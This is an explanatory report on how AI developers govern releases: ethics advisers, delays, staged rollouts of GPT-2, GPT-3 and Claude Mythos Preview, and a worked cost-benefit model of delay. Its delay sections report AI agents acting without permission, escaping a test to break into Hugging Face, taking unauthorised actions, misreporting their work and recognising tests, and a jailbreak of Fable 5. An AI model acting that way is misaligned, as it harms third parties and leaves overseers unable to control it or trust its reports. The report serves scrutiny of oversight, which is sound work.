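The council's warning may still have contributed to the indefinite hold. OpenAI said it would do long-term research on sexually explicit chats and emotional attachment before deciding on a product, and emotional attachment was the council's main worry. But staff had raised it too, so it is unclear whether the council prompted the research. The warning may also have had an effect through publicity, but only because someone leaked it. The Journal published its story in March, before the hold, and "sexy suicide coach" is the kind of phrase that worries investors.

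As of September 2026, the adult-content option still had no launch date and ChatGPT still restricted erotic content, according to Crítica's *ChatGPT avalia liberar opção de conteúdo para adultos* (2026).

### Objections from employees

OpenAI's employees had a better record on this subject than its outside council. In 2021 its safety staff saw warning signs in the mental health of some people who spent long periods with AI. Their moderation tools were too crude to separate ordinary erotica from illegal or non-consensual material, and they feared that sexual chat would crowd out every other use. Late that year they wrote these concerns into some of OpenAI's first content policies, and the company banned erotica.

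In 2024 a group of OpenAI employees and executives proposed several porn-related products. Colleagues replied that the company was already struggling to offer its core services safely, especially to users with mental health problems, and the proposals lapsed. The public learned of the dispute only when the Journal described it two years later.

The employees had two advantages over the council. They worked at the company while it was still forming its plans, and by 2024 they were defending an existing rule, so they would get their way if nothing changed. The council had to persuade OpenAI to abandon something its chief executive had already publicly promised.

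Employees also have more to lose. Ryan Beiermeister, a vice president of product policy, spoke out against adult mode, and OpenAI later fired her. The company says it fired her over a sex discrimination matter, not her opposition, and she denies the allegation. A former senior employee told the Financial Times that the project had contributed to their decision to leave, according to Business Today (2026). In October 2026 OpenAI also defended firing several safety researchers for an alleged "breach of trust". The researchers said their dismissal would make safety workers afraid to raise concerns, according to CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"*. OpenAI disputes these accounts of its motives, and none of them proves retaliation, but staff who suspect it may not voice their next objection.

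### Chloé Bakalar's departure

OpenAI's head of ethics, Chloé Bakalar, left in July 2026, less than a year after joining from Meta, where she had been chief ethicist. OpenAI did not announce her departure, which became public in August when the Financial Times published *OpenAI’s head of ethics leaves start-up less than a year after joining*.

Bakalar's reason for leaving isn't public. She declined to comment, and an OpenAI spokesperson thanked her for her contributions. The company's head of safety systems and its chief futurist left around the same time. Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* (2026) links the wider executive departures to a change of strategy before an expected stock market listing, and one of its sources called them an overdue removal of underperforming leaders. Neither explanation is specific to Bakalar. She was at OpenAI throughout the argument over adult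 mode, but the Financial Times doesn't connect it with her exit, and the timing alone is no reason to assume a link.

Her job covered ethical approaches to developing models, how people interact with AI, and the debate over machine consciousness. A person familiar with the role said that she was the company's only dedicated ethicist and that no one had replaced her. OpenAI replied that AI ethics "doesn't live with one owner or team" and that several research teams deal with it while building models.

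Bakalar had said something similar. According to the Financial Times, she told a conference that no AI developer should rely on a single employee for its conscience. This makes sense, because an engineer choosing training data may face an ethical question months before any reviewer hears of it. But that engineer also has to finish the model. If everyone is responsible for ethics and nobody has the job of objecting, a company can easily reach launch day without anyone asking whether it should launch. A developer can give every team some responsibility and still name one person who must sign the review.

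### The "ethics washing" objection

"Ethics washing" is the charge that a company uses ethicists, principles or advisory boards to look responsible while its decisions stay the same. Critics argue that the company gets most of the benefit on the day it announces the board. It picks the members, chooses what to ask them and can ignore the answer, so the announcement commits it to very little. Customers and politicians may then worry less about the company than they should.

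Critics have a good example in OpenAI's council. The company presented it as a guide to healthy interactions with AI, and within hours its chief executive announced a feature that the members would oppose. Axon announced plans for Taser-equipped drones in June 2022, a few weeks after its ethics board had voted 8 to 4 against a pilot, and nine members resigned. Resignation is about the strongest protest available to advisers without a veto, but it also leaves the company with fewer people to object next time.

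Google's 2019 advisory council is also often mentioned, but it's weaker evidence because it lasted only nine days, too short a time to show whether the company would have listened to it.

Defenders of ethics advice reply that most of it works before there is any public dispute. Suppose a company's reviewers object to 20 features in a year, and the company quietly changes 18 of them. The other two reach the newspapers. Readers see only these failures and reasonably conclude that the reviewers are useless.

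That's a fair point about the evidence, and the 2024 proposals at OpenAI are an example of an objection that succeeded out of public view. Still, a company can claim any number of quiet successes that nobody can check. For example, OpenAI's account of the parental controls is plausible, but it comes from the company, and the changes it describes were easy to make. The experts helped decide the order of the features and the tone of the messages, and there's no sign that they asked OpenAI to give up anything it wanted.

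These few cases suggest that advisers have more influence over how a company builds something than over whether it does, but they can't show how common either pattern is. To check this at a particular company, an outsider would need the dated advice and a description of the product before and after it. The critics are probably right about that company if only wording and settings changed, but the defenders have a reasonable argument if the advice stopped some products from being released or delayed them considerably.

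### Terms that give advice more weight

The most useful term is that the company asks for advice before it announces anything. OpenAI was already consulting some of the future council members when it developed the parental controls, so before Altman's post it could have asked them an open question about erotica, such as what evidence would justify allowing erotic chat and for whom. By January it was presenting a decision, and agreeing with the council would have meant backing down publicly. A product may change so much after early advice that the advice no longer fits, so the reviewers need to see the product again before launch.

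Next, the company should answer each objection in writing. OpenAI gave the Journal some answers in March, but none included a standard that adult mode could have failed. The last column shows answers that would have included one.

| Worry | OpenAI's answer to the press | A more useful written answer |
|---|---|---|
| Minors will get in | Age prediction matches the industry and can't be foolproof | The highest share of minors that OpenAI would accept classing as adults, and a test result below it |
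| Users will become dependent | Models learn not to encourage exclusive relationships, and remind users that they need real-world ones | Results of a trial comparing adults with and without the feature |
| Harm may appear only after months | OpenAI has a plan to monitor long-term effects | A result that would make OpenAI withdraw the feature, and the date on which it will check |

The company can still disagree in its written answer. It could say that it accepts some extra dependence among adults because it values their freedom to choose. The council could then dispute that judgement directly, and the company would find it harder to claim later that nobody had foreseen the problem.

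Reviewers also need access to the company's board of directors. Managers who have promised a product are badly placed to judge an objection to it, especially if the chief executive made the promise. Directors can compare the reviewers' advice with the legal and financial risks, which were considerable in OpenAI's case. They may want the revenue as much as the managers do, so access to them guarantees only a second hearing. A sensible rule would require that hearing whenever the reviewers object unanimously.

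The last term is the reviewers' freedom to publish. The public learned of the council's objection about two months after the meeting, from unnamed sources, and still doesn't know whether there was a vote. A short signed statement would have been fairer to everyone, including OpenAI, which could have replied to the council's arguments instead of one member's most quotable phrase. However, a company may tell its reviewers less if it expects them to publish. A reasonable compromise is to let them publish their conclusions and reasons after a fixed period, perhaps 30 days, with trade secrets and personal data removed. If the company plans to launch sooner, the period should end before the launch.

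## Delaying a release

When reviewers find a problem that a company can't fix by the launch date, it can postpone the release. How much a delay helps depends on who can still use the model in the meantime and what rivals release while the company waits.

### Four kinds of delay

A company can delay a model at four different stages.

| Stage on hold | Who can use the model meanwhile | Example from 2026 |
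|---|---|---|
| Training | Nobody, since the model doesn't exist yet | Anthropic's next model |
| Internal use | A few staff, mainly for testing | One frontier model at Anthropic |
| Limited release | The developer's staff | OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Astra |
| General release | Staff and perhaps selected customers | Newer Anthropic models |

A company can go ahead with one stage of a release while it delays the next. In September, OpenAI gave its GPT-6 Astra model to a limited set of organisations, and paying ChatGPT users had to wait a few more days, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI's new model aces the benchmarks* (2026).

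Amodei's essay of 30 November covers delays at three of the stages. Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that the six-week delay to pretraining, the first stage of training, runs to January and is mainly meant to protect Anthropic's weights from theft and to improve the next model's alignment. Amodei said no security incident had prompted the decision. According to Business Today's *Anthropic delays next AI model training by six weeks*, Anthropic had already moved dozens of people to security, alignment and monitoring, and was now moving well over 100. It had also fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. Smaller research projects continued.

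The pause on general releases has no end date because it lasts until the misuse classifiers improve. Readers of reports that merge the two decisions might wrongly expect the paused models in January. According to Johnson, the third delay, which limited internal use of one frontier model, gave Anthropic time to strengthen its monitoring and controls.

The pause also didn't stop Anthropic from launching products that autumn. It released Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November, three weeks before the essay, according to *Same Song, New Ticker*, a critical blog post from Tech Trenches. The post also objects that nobody outside the company saw the original November date or will see the day training starts. The complaint is fair, but the blogger accepts that Anthropic probably did move something. Anthropic had already disclosed a training delay of "more than a month" in its stock market filing of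 26 October, where a false statement carries legal risk.

Developers can also pause training after an incident. *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic stopped training some unreleased models for several weeks after two incidents came to light in late July. In one, Claude Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions.

### GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra is a clearer case of a company holding back a finished model because of its test results. On 28 September, OpenAI said it would not go ahead with the launch it had planned for October 2026 in ChatGPT and its programming tool Codex.

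Saachi Jain, the head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" on staying within scope and authorisation, which means doing only what the user has allowed, or on how it reported its work back to the user. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* relays the Wall Street Journal's original report that the model sometimes carried on with a task without asking permission, and in some cases used external tools even when that could be unsafe. It was also less reliable than its predecessor at explaining what it had done.

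Jain told the Journal that the model had done worse than the previous version in two safety tests, but the newspaper didn't name the tests, according to Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'*. Without names or scores, outsiders can't tell whether the model narrowly missed a strict standard or failed badly.

OpenAI has an incentive to accept some of this behaviour. Customers dislike models that give up at the first obstacle, a habit OpenAI calls "laziness", and GPT-6.1 Astra was less prone to it than earlier models. In CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*, Jain described a trade-off between laziness and this behaviour. An agent that looks for a way round every obstacle will sometimes bypass one that someone put there on purpose.

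It isn't clear who made the decision. Jain explained it publicly without naming the person or committee responsible. Beaumont, in *OpenAI delays new AI model over security concerns*, says only that the company's researchers had raised the concerns. Fazl Barez of the University of Oxford welcomed the decision in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out*, but said that outsiders need a way to learn how companies reach such decisions, and that independent bodies should oversee them.

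OpenAI scrapped the version but kept the underlying model. It planned to look for the root cause and then correct it with reinforcement learning, a kind of training that rewards chosen behaviour, according to Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior*. On 17 November it released GPT-6.2 Astra. Customers got their upgrade two and a half to seven weeks late, depending on which October date OpenAI had planned.

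It's hard to say how much safer the new version was. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), the safety document for the release, compares it with GPT-6 Astra, the last version customers had used. The two performed similarly on most alignment tests, but a passage quoted in thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* says the new model was more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting its work. Poor reporting was one of the two reasons OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1. The new model may still be much better than GPT-6.1, but because OpenAI gave no scores in September, outsiders can't check whether the model improved or OpenAI changed its standard for release.

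### What staff can still do

In its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic disclosed an unreleased system called "Model 2", which appeared to be more powerful than Mythos, its best available model. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* reports that the company had no plans to release Model 2, but that staff were using it and Mythos 5 "heavily" for programming, data generation and autonomous tasks.

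Anthropic told Axios that it routinely trains exploratory versions it doesn't intend to sell, and that Model 2 was one of them, so the model isn't evidence that the company was holding back a product for safety. But the case shows that a model's public release date may be a poor guide to when it starts to have effects. In the same risk report, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk from misaligned models in high-stakes situations from "very low" to "low", citing recent security incidents. It was also less confident in its assessment of Model 2 than in its earlier assessments, because its most concrete tests no longer registered improvements in the models' abilities.

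Keeping a model inside the company stops fraudsters from signing up to use it, but it doesn't stop the model from breaking out of a test, as several did in 2026. Staff can also use the model to help build its successor, so the company may fall behind in sales during a delay while its research speeds up. Someone could also steal the weights before the launch.

Anthropic limits internal use of its models and has also started experimenting with a waiting period. After training a model that "advances the frontier", the company will wait 14 days before using it for research meant to make future models more capable. Safety and security work can begin as soon as the company approves the model for internal use. Amodei wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days for models much more capable than earlier ones.

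The exemption makes the rule hard to check. A researcher who uses the new model to find mistakes in training data could be improving its safety, its abilities or both, and Tech Trenches points out that Anthropic itself decides which. Amodei suggests that an outside evaluator could judge such cases. To do so, the evaluator would need a log of every job that used the model during the 14 days.

### How long to wait

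Suppose a company has finished a model that criminals could use for fraud. Misuse would cause 10 units of harm a month without new safeguards and 4 with them. The safeguards take a month and a half to build. After 4 months, a rival will release an equally capable model without comparable safeguards, and the criminals will all be able to use that instead. The company and its customers lose 5 units of benefit for each month of delay.

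Let D be the delay and L the time until the rival's release, both in months. The comparison is with releasing the model at once and never adding the safeguards. During the delay the company prevents all 10 units a month. Between its own release and the rival's, the safeguards prevent 6 a month. For any delay up to L that is long enough to finish the safeguards, the net gain is therefore

10D + 6(L − D) − 5D

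When L is 4 months, this simplifies to 24 − D. After the rival's release, further delay adds cost without preventing more misuse, so the net gain is 40 − 5D.

| Delay | Harm prevented by waiting | Harm prevented by safeguards after release | Lost benefit | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 months | 15 | 15 | 7.5 | 22.5 |
| 4 months | 40 | 0 | 20 | 20 |
| 6 months | 40 | 0 | 30 | 10 |

The company should release the model as soon as the safeguards work. After that, another month of waiting prevents only the 4 units of harm that would get past the safeguards, and it loses 5 units. If a month of delay lost only 3 units, the company should wait until the rival's release, for a gain of 28 units.

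In this example, releasing too early is a much bigger mistake than waiting slightly too long. If the company releases the model after one month, before the safeguards are ready, it gains only 5 units. With two more weeks of work, it would gain 22.5.

These results depend on strong assumptions. The harm and the lost benefit are in the same units, so somebody has already decided how much fraud a month of the product's usefulness is worth. The monthly figures stay constant, and the company knows the rival's release date, which in practice it would have to guess. The lost benefit also stays at 5 after the rival's release, which is doubtful because customers could then buy the rival's model. They would lose less from the delay, and the company might lose more.

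The most important assumption is that the company would never add safeguards if it didn't delay. A company that runs the model on its own servers could release it at once and add the safeguards six weeks later. Compared with that plan, a six-week delay prevents 15 units of harm but loses 7.5 units of benefit, for a net gain of 7.5 rather than 22.5. If the company releases the weights, it can't add safeguards to copies people have already downloaded, so 22.5 is the better estimate.

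If the safeguards take six months to build, waiting for them gains 10 units, but releasing the model without them on the day the rival launches gains 20. The rival's managers can do the same calculation, and each company may then hurry because it expects the other to. If each company could rely on the other to wait, neither would have this reason to release an unprotected model.

### Harm from the model's own actions

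The calculation changes if the harm comes from the model rather than from criminals. Suppose the 10 units are damage the model does while working for ordinary customers, such as deleting files or entering computer systems without permission, and that a fix would reduce this to 4. A rival's launch doesn't fix the company's model, so releasing it with the fault would still cause the damage.

A six-month delay that ends with a working fix would prevent 96 units of harm over a year, 60 before the release and 36 after it. Subtracting the 30 units of lost benefit leaves a net gain of 66, compared with 10 in the misuse example. The fix is worth finishing even if it comes long after the rival's launch.

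Customers could still suffer some of this harm if they get tired of waiting and switch to a rival's model with the same fault. But a model with the same abilities needn't have the same faults. Even two versions from one company can differ a lot. GPT-6.1 Astra, for example, was more capable than its predecessor in some ways but worse at staying within its instructions.

### Writing the condition that ends a delay

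The company should decide in advance what "ready" means, since so much depends on whether the safeguards or the fix are ready. The conditions Anthropic and OpenAI have announced leave this almost entirely to the companies' judgement. The numbers in the last column are invented.

| Delay | Announced condition | A condition that the company could fail |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's general releases | Misuse classifiers reach the standard that more capable models require | They catch 99% of dangerous requests in a new set written by outsiders, and block fewer than 1 in 1,000 harmless ones |
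| Anthropic's next training run | The company is satisfied with its safety and security progress | A hired team with an ordinary employee's access fails to copy the weights in four weeks |
| OpenAI's pause in training its top models | It is "confident" that it has additional safeguards | No agent reaches an outside website in 3,000 attempts on the new network |

The third pause was separate from the shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra. OpenAI stopped training its most advanced models in late September, after its agents had exceeded their instructions. It resumed after cutting off the models' internet access, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026). An outsider could verify that change, and if OpenAI already had it in mind when the pause began, it could have named it then as its condition for resuming.

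*Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency* (Karnofsky, 2024) makes a case for tolerating some vagueness in if-then commitments, in which a company promises certain safeguards if its models reach certain abilities. Karnofsky argues that research on AI risks could take decades to mature, so companies should publish rough commitments early, notice the problems and revise them. In his view, critics should pay less attention to missing rigour and more to how often a company revises its rules. This argument is persuasive for a policy about models that don't exist yet, but less so for a finished model that has just failed a test, because the company already has a score and presumably some idea of an acceptable result.

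OpenAI has shown that a measure of this kind is possible. In July its agents escaped from a test and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI then built an evaluation that gives a model a difficult or impossible task and records whether the model goes beyond the task's intended scope. GPT-5.6 Sol, tested without its deployment safeguards, went beyond the authorised target in 48% of cases, while GPT-6 Astra did so in 0%. A release condition for later versions could set a maximum rate on that test.

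A good score can still be misleading, partly because of chance. If a model oversteps in none of 300 runs, the upper limit on its true rate is still about 1% at 95% confidence. Lowering that limit to 0.1% would take 3,000 runs without overstepping. The condition should therefore state the number of runs as well as the score.

Training on the test is a more serious problem. Barez warns that training a model to do better on the tests that revealed a fault doesn't necessarily remove the fault, so the improvement has to hold outside those tests too. A company can keep some tests away from the people who train the model, or ask outsiders to write new ones after training ends. Even then, the model may recognise that it's being tested, and GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of this than GPT-6 Astra. Logs from limited use on real work can help the company check whether the model behaves the same outside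 a test.

To be usable, the condition would have to limit overstepping and also require the model to complete a certain share of permitted tasks. With only the limit, a model could pass by refusing every task, just as a classifier could catch every criminal by blocking every request. GPT-6.1 Astra had to stay within scope while still putting enough effort into permitted work.

Finally, the condition should come with a date and a plan for what happens if the model hasn't passed by then. Anthropic will review its training delay in January and continue it if progress is too slow, which at least makes more delay the default. For the general release, the company could promise to publish the test results on a fixed day, whether or not it lifts the pause.

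### Competition and the changed pledge

A company that delays a release may lose customers to one that doesn't. Anthropic finished training its first Claude model in the summer of 2022 but held it back for more safety tests. OpenAI launched ChatGPT about three months later. TIME's *Inside Anthropic* reports that the decision probably cost Anthropic billions of dollars, and that the race Amodei had hoped to avoid began anyway. Amodei said he suspected the decision was right, but that it was "not totally clear-cut".

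Anthropic then formally promised, in its Responsible Scaling Policy of 2023, not to release models above certain levels of capability until it had strong enough safety measures. It has loosened the policy more than once. In the first version, it promised to define each new level of risk by the time its models reached the level below. In May 2025 it released Claude Opus 4 under the third level without having fully defined the fourth, according to Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments*. Anthropic replied that its current policy did include thresholds for the fourth level, though these were less detailed than the original promise required.

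In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its unconditional pledge to pause. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reports that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

The argument for the change is that a careful company achieves little by stopping alone. Less careful companies would continue, and soon they would have the best models and the most influence over how the industry behaves. In his November essay, Amodei makes a related argument that responsible practices spread when other companies copy them, and that a leading company has more influence over the rest. He also says democracies must not let authoritarian states build powerful AI first. According to WPXI, he estimates that US companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models.

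Critics reply that the new pledge lapses in a close race, which is when companies are most tempted to cut corners. Anthropic also judges for itself whether its lead is significant. Tech Trenches objected similarly to a later pledge, from June, under which Anthropic would slow down only if every rival did the same. It called this "a pledge that never has to be kept", because at least one rival would always refuse. In 2025, Obsolete had asked what a commitment means if a company can withdraw it without public scrutiny. Amodei concedes one argument against staying in front, which is that a company in the lead speeds up the whole field.

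The November delays are some evidence for Anthropic's side. The company delayed training by at least six weeks even though, as Amodei said, US rivals are rarely more than a few months apart. But Anthropic chose the length of the delay and the standard for ending it, so this doesn't show what it would do if a rival were about to overtake it. How much the delay cost Anthropic is also uncertain. Its shares rose 15.9% on the day the essay came out, but the index company MSCI was adding the stock to its global indexes that day, which forced some funds to buy, so the rise may have had little to do with the delay.

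An exception for competition makes more sense for some harms than for others. A company could reasonably make one for misuse once its model would add little marginal risk, but not for a model that breaks into other people's systems. The company might still argue that it must stay ahead to influence the industry. That argument is almost impossible to test and would justify nearly any release.

### When a government orders the delay

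A government can impose a delay that the developer doesn't want. In June 2026 the US government restricted Claude Fable 5, citing a jailbreak (a technique for getting round a model's safeguards) posted on X on 10 June. The Next Web reports that Anthropic reviewed the technique and found that it produced only "minor, previously known vulnerabilities". By 15 June the company had sent senior staff to Washington to negotiate with the Commerce Department. By November it was selling a later version of the model.

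The two sides disagreed about how serious the problem was, but any order of this kind also raises the question of what would count as fixing it. A developer can usually block one published technique and show that it no longer works, but can't show that nobody will ever find another, for the same reason that red teaming can't prove a system safe, so an order to make a model impossible to jailbreak would in practice be a ban. A more workable order would specify the technique, the dangerous answers it must no longer produce and the success rate the government would accept.

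Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, asked a state court to stop OpenAI from training new models without independent oversight. He challenged Altman to join the request if Altman had meant what he said about slowing down.

Amodei now wants a federal law that lets regulators pause the training or deployment of a model if its safety hasn't kept up with its abilities. Johnson reports that Amodei prefers such pauses to limits on computing power, because a company can end the pause sooner by making its technology safer. Amodei suggested that a federal centre for AI standards could decide when a pause is justified.

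Anthropic's lobbying in October was more cautious. According to Tech Trenches, the company had been pitching a draft bill in Congress that would have let only the Commerce Department ask for a halt, and only from a federal judge in Washington. The department would have had to show an imminent risk of more than a billion dollars in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. The Fable 5 jailbreak would have fallen far short of that threshold if Anthropic was right about it.

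## Releasing in stages

In a staged release, a company lets a few people use a model first, or gives everyone a weaker version, while it works on safeguards. It uses the time before the next stage to watch for misuse and study possible harms. Stages have no standard length, but Solaiman notes that substantial research on social effects takes weeks, months or sometimes years.

A developer that publishes weights can release the smallest version of a model first and larger versions later, because people can't misuse the larger versions before they have them. A developer that hosts its model can instead give access to a few organisations first and gradually admit more. A leak of the weights can cut a staged release short. In 2022 Stability AI offered a hosted version of its image generator, Stable Diffusion, before releasing the weights, but the weights leaked 12 days after the hosted launch.

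A company might stage a release so that it can use what it learns from early use to correct faults before they affect more people. It might also want to give defenders a head start. If a model is good at finding security flaws, software maintainers can use it to find and fix flaws in their code before criminals get an equally good model.

Defenders who get a head start should be trustworthy, so a company will learn little about misuse from watching them. Suppose one customer in 10,000 would use the model for crime. A first stage of 50 customers would almost certainly include no criminals, and a stage of 1,000 would have only about a 10% chance of including one. The company would need about 30,000 customers for a 95% chance, and more if it picked them for their good reputations. Even then, it would have to notice what the criminal was doing.

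### When to open the next stage

As with a delay, the company should write down in advance what would end each stage. The table gives an example for a hypothetical model that finds security flaws, and the numbers are invented.

| Who has access | What the company observes | When it opens the next stage |
|---|---|---|
| Staff and hired testers | Ways around the safeguards, and actions nobody asked for | Testers get no working attack in 1,000 attempts |
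| 50 organisations that maintain software | How many flaws they fix, and who is really using each account | They have fixed 70% of the serious flaws, and most users have installed the fixes |
| 5,000 security professionals | Misuse, and legitimate work that the safeguards block | The company catches 19 of 20 planted accounts within a day |
| Everyone | New kinds of misuse | No further stage, but the company can close this one |

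The planted accounts belong to testers who pose as criminals. Real criminals will be rare in the early stages, so without these testers, if the company found no misuse, it couldn't tell whether there was none or its monitoring had missed it.

The second stage depends on fixing flaws because finding them doesn't protect anyone. A company that only wants to learn from early use could drop this condition and move on sooner.

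The company also needs a rule for going back a stage. With hosted access, it can suspend the newest group of users. If it has published the weights of a small model, it can only withhold the next size.

### GPT-2

OpenAI ran the first large trial of staged release in 2019 with GPT-2, a model that wrote fairly convincing English prose. The company had trained four sizes of the model and at first released only the smallest, without the training data. It hoped the delay would allow time to test for bias, prepare for misuse and let society adapt, according to *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021).

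| Weights | Released in 2019 | Readers' credibility score, out of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 124 million | February | None given |
| 355 million | May | 6.07 |
| 774 million | August | 6.72 |
| 1.5 billion | November | 6.91 |

OpenAI's *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019) explained that releasing in stages allowed time to analyse risks and benefits as the models grew. In August 2019 OpenAI said that it planned to release the largest model in a few months, but that findings from its research partners or malicious use of the 774-million-parameter version could change the plan. These conditions were loose, since OpenAI did not say which findings would be bad enough to change it.

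Four universities and institutes studied the models, including the unreleased one. Researchers at Cornell tested whether people believed GPT-2's writing. In one group, 72% of readers judged its news articles credible, compared with 83% for real New York Times articles. A person had picked some of the samples, as a propagandist might, so the model would probably have done worse without that selection. OpenAI said that results like these made it more cautious about releasing language models, but it published the results alongside the 774-million-parameter model.

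The credibility scores in the table come from a later Cornell survey. They rose by 0.65 points between the second and third sizes but only 0.19 between the third and fourth, although the model roughly doubled in size each time. OpenAI said the smaller increase made it more inclined to release the largest version. This is a good example of how staging by size should work, since the company compared neighbouring sizes before releasing the larger one. But the survey measured only whether readers found the text credible, not how much money GPT-2 would save someone running a propaganda campaign, which matters at least as much.

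To study deliberate misuse, researchers at the Middlebury Institute's centre on terrorism and extremism fine-tuned GPT-2 on white supremacist, Marxist, jihadist and anarchist positions. They found that it could produce propaganda for all four, but did not show that any extremists had used it this way. The University of Oregon worked on tests for bias, and the University of Texas at Austin studied whether fine-tuning made the model's text harder to detect.

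OpenAI also built its own detector, which recognised about 95% of text from the largest model. But the company had estimated in August that a working system would need to be 99.9% to 99.99% accurate. Suppose a website has a million posts, including 10,000 generated by GPT-2, and the detector classifies 95% of each kind correctly. It flags 9,500 of the GPT-2 posts, but also 49,500 that people wrote. At 99.9% accuracy, it flags 9,990 of the GPT-2 posts and only 990 that people wrote. OpenAI released the detector to help researchers, while admitting that it could also help people evade detection.

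By August, OpenAI had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2. Some other developers held back their own models. Hugging Face decided not to release a large one, and AI21 Labs, a start-up, released only a 345-million-parameter version of its text generator. But releasing a model in stages by size works only while everyone who can build the larger version waits, and by November others had released larger language models than GPT-2. OpenAI still released its largest version, to give the research community an example of a complete staged release.

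OpenAI reported in November that it had seen "no strong evidence of misuse so far", only some discussion of using GPT-2 for spam and phishing. It acknowledged that it couldn't know about every threat and that determined people could replicate a model without waiting for its release.

### The argument over GPT-2

Critics objected that OpenAI had withheld the model without a rigorous assessment of its risks, and the timing supports them. OpenAI made its decision in February because of a plausible worry, then commissioned research to test that worry. Its partners' findings on credibility and propaganda came out in August and November.

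They also complained that OpenAI had shut academics out. In *The Artefacts of Intelligence*, a doctoral thesis based partly on 42 interviews with AI researchers between 2019 and 2021, Shevlane explains that they objected because researchers in the field normally publish the model along with the paper, so that others can check that it performs as described and build on it. Apart from OpenAI's few partners, anyone who wanted to check the full GPT-2 had to reproduce it first.

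Defenders of the decision replied that OpenAI could release the model later but could never recall it once released, so nine months was a fairly short wait to avoid what might be a permanent mistake. They also saw GPT-2 as practice for more dangerous models. Researchers used to publishing everything at once needed time to learn to publish more cautiously, and it was safer to learn on a model that might prove harmless.

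The critics were right about the risk assessment, and OpenAI could have answered much of the complaint about access by letting more academics use the full model. The defenders' point that a release can't be reversed is still a good reason for a short delay when the evidence is poor. It's a weaker reason for a long delay, because it applies equally well however long the model has been withheld.

OpenAI found little misuse of GPT-2, but that doesn't settle the argument for either side. Staging may have prevented misuse, GPT-2 may have been too incoherent to be worth using, or spammers may have been content with their existing tools. Some misuse may also have gone unnoticed, which is quite likely because the best detector misses one text in 20 and nobody is running it on most of the internet.

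To separate these explanations, OpenAI would have needed a comparison, such as a similar model that another company had released all at once. Three sizes of GPT-2 were public before November, so comparing misuse before and after the final release would have measured only the effect of that release.

### GPT-3 and the move to hosted access

In 2020, OpenAI kept the weights of GPT-3, GPT-2's much larger successor, private and let researchers and developers use the model through an API. The company could then decide repeatedly who could use the same model and for what, whereas with GPT-2 it had decided once whether to publish each size.

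Shevlane lists two strengths of the API as a way of governing a model. The first is "risk disaggregation". A developer can judge each use separately, for example by allowing a program that summarises legal documents and refusing one that writes product reviews. With published weights, it has to accept all uses or none. The second is iteration, meaning the developer can change its rules as it learns. When AI Dungeon began producing violent sexual scenes, the game still depended on OpenAI's servers, so OpenAI could have demanded changes or cut it off.

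Each request to a hosted model passes through the developer's servers, so the developer can see the prompt, the answer and the account that made the request. It can limit how much each account uses, add a filter or cancel the account. It can't see what happens to the text afterwards. A request for a friendly email from a bank may come from a bank or from someone pretending to be one, and a banned user may come back under another name.

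GPT-3's size also made it harder to reproduce. Shevlane describes how an undergraduate managed to reproduce GPT-2, but the cost of training GPT-3 was harder to meet. Shevlane calls this protection a "compute moat". It lasts only until other companies can afford to train a similar model.

Academics again got less access than they wanted. An API lets researchers ask a model questions but not look at its weights or see what other people ask it. Shevlane calls research into how people used GPT-3 a missed opportunity. These limits are serious if the purpose of staging is to learn from early use, because only the developer learns from it and outsiders have to accept the developer's account.

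### Claude Mythos Preview

In April 2026, Anthropic made the best-known attempt so far to give defenders a head start. Its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, was better than all but the most skilled people at finding and exploiting software flaws, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026). Instead of releasing the model generally, Anthropic gave hosted access to organisations that could use it for defence.

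Anthropic's 11 launch partners were Amazon Web Services, Apple, Broadcom, Cisco, CrowdStrike, Google, JPMorganChase, the Linux Foundation, Microsoft, Nvidia and Palo Alto Networks. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access. Anthropic chose them because so many people depend on their code. It expected models with similar skills to spread soon, perhaps to developers less committed to safety, and wanted to use the time before then.

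Anthropic offered up to $100 million in credits for using Mythos Preview and gave $4 million to open-source security organisations. It planned to develop new safeguards on a forthcoming Claude Opus model, which would be less dangerous if the safeguards failed. Anthropic staged Mythos Preview by user, but it also used the idea behind GPT-2's staged release, which was to learn from a weaker model first.

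Among its first results, the model found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. The flaw let an attacker crash a machine just by connecting to it. The model also found a 16-year-old flaw in FFmpeg, a widely used video program, in a line of code that automated tests had run five million times without detecting the problem. The maintainers had already fixed both flaws when Anthropic described them.

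Many security experts took the announcement seriously. On the day of the launch, Willison (2026) accepted the case for the restriction in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary*. Rich Mogull of the Cloud Security Alliance, a nonprofit, called the model "in a different league". IT Brew's *With Project Glasswing, CSA warns IT pros to prepare* (2026) reported that sceptics thought calling a model too dangerous to release was a marketing strategy. The UK's AI Security Institute found that Mythos Preview was the first model to complete both of the institute's simulated multistep attacks, so Anthropic had not invented the danger, though the publicity probably helped the company too.

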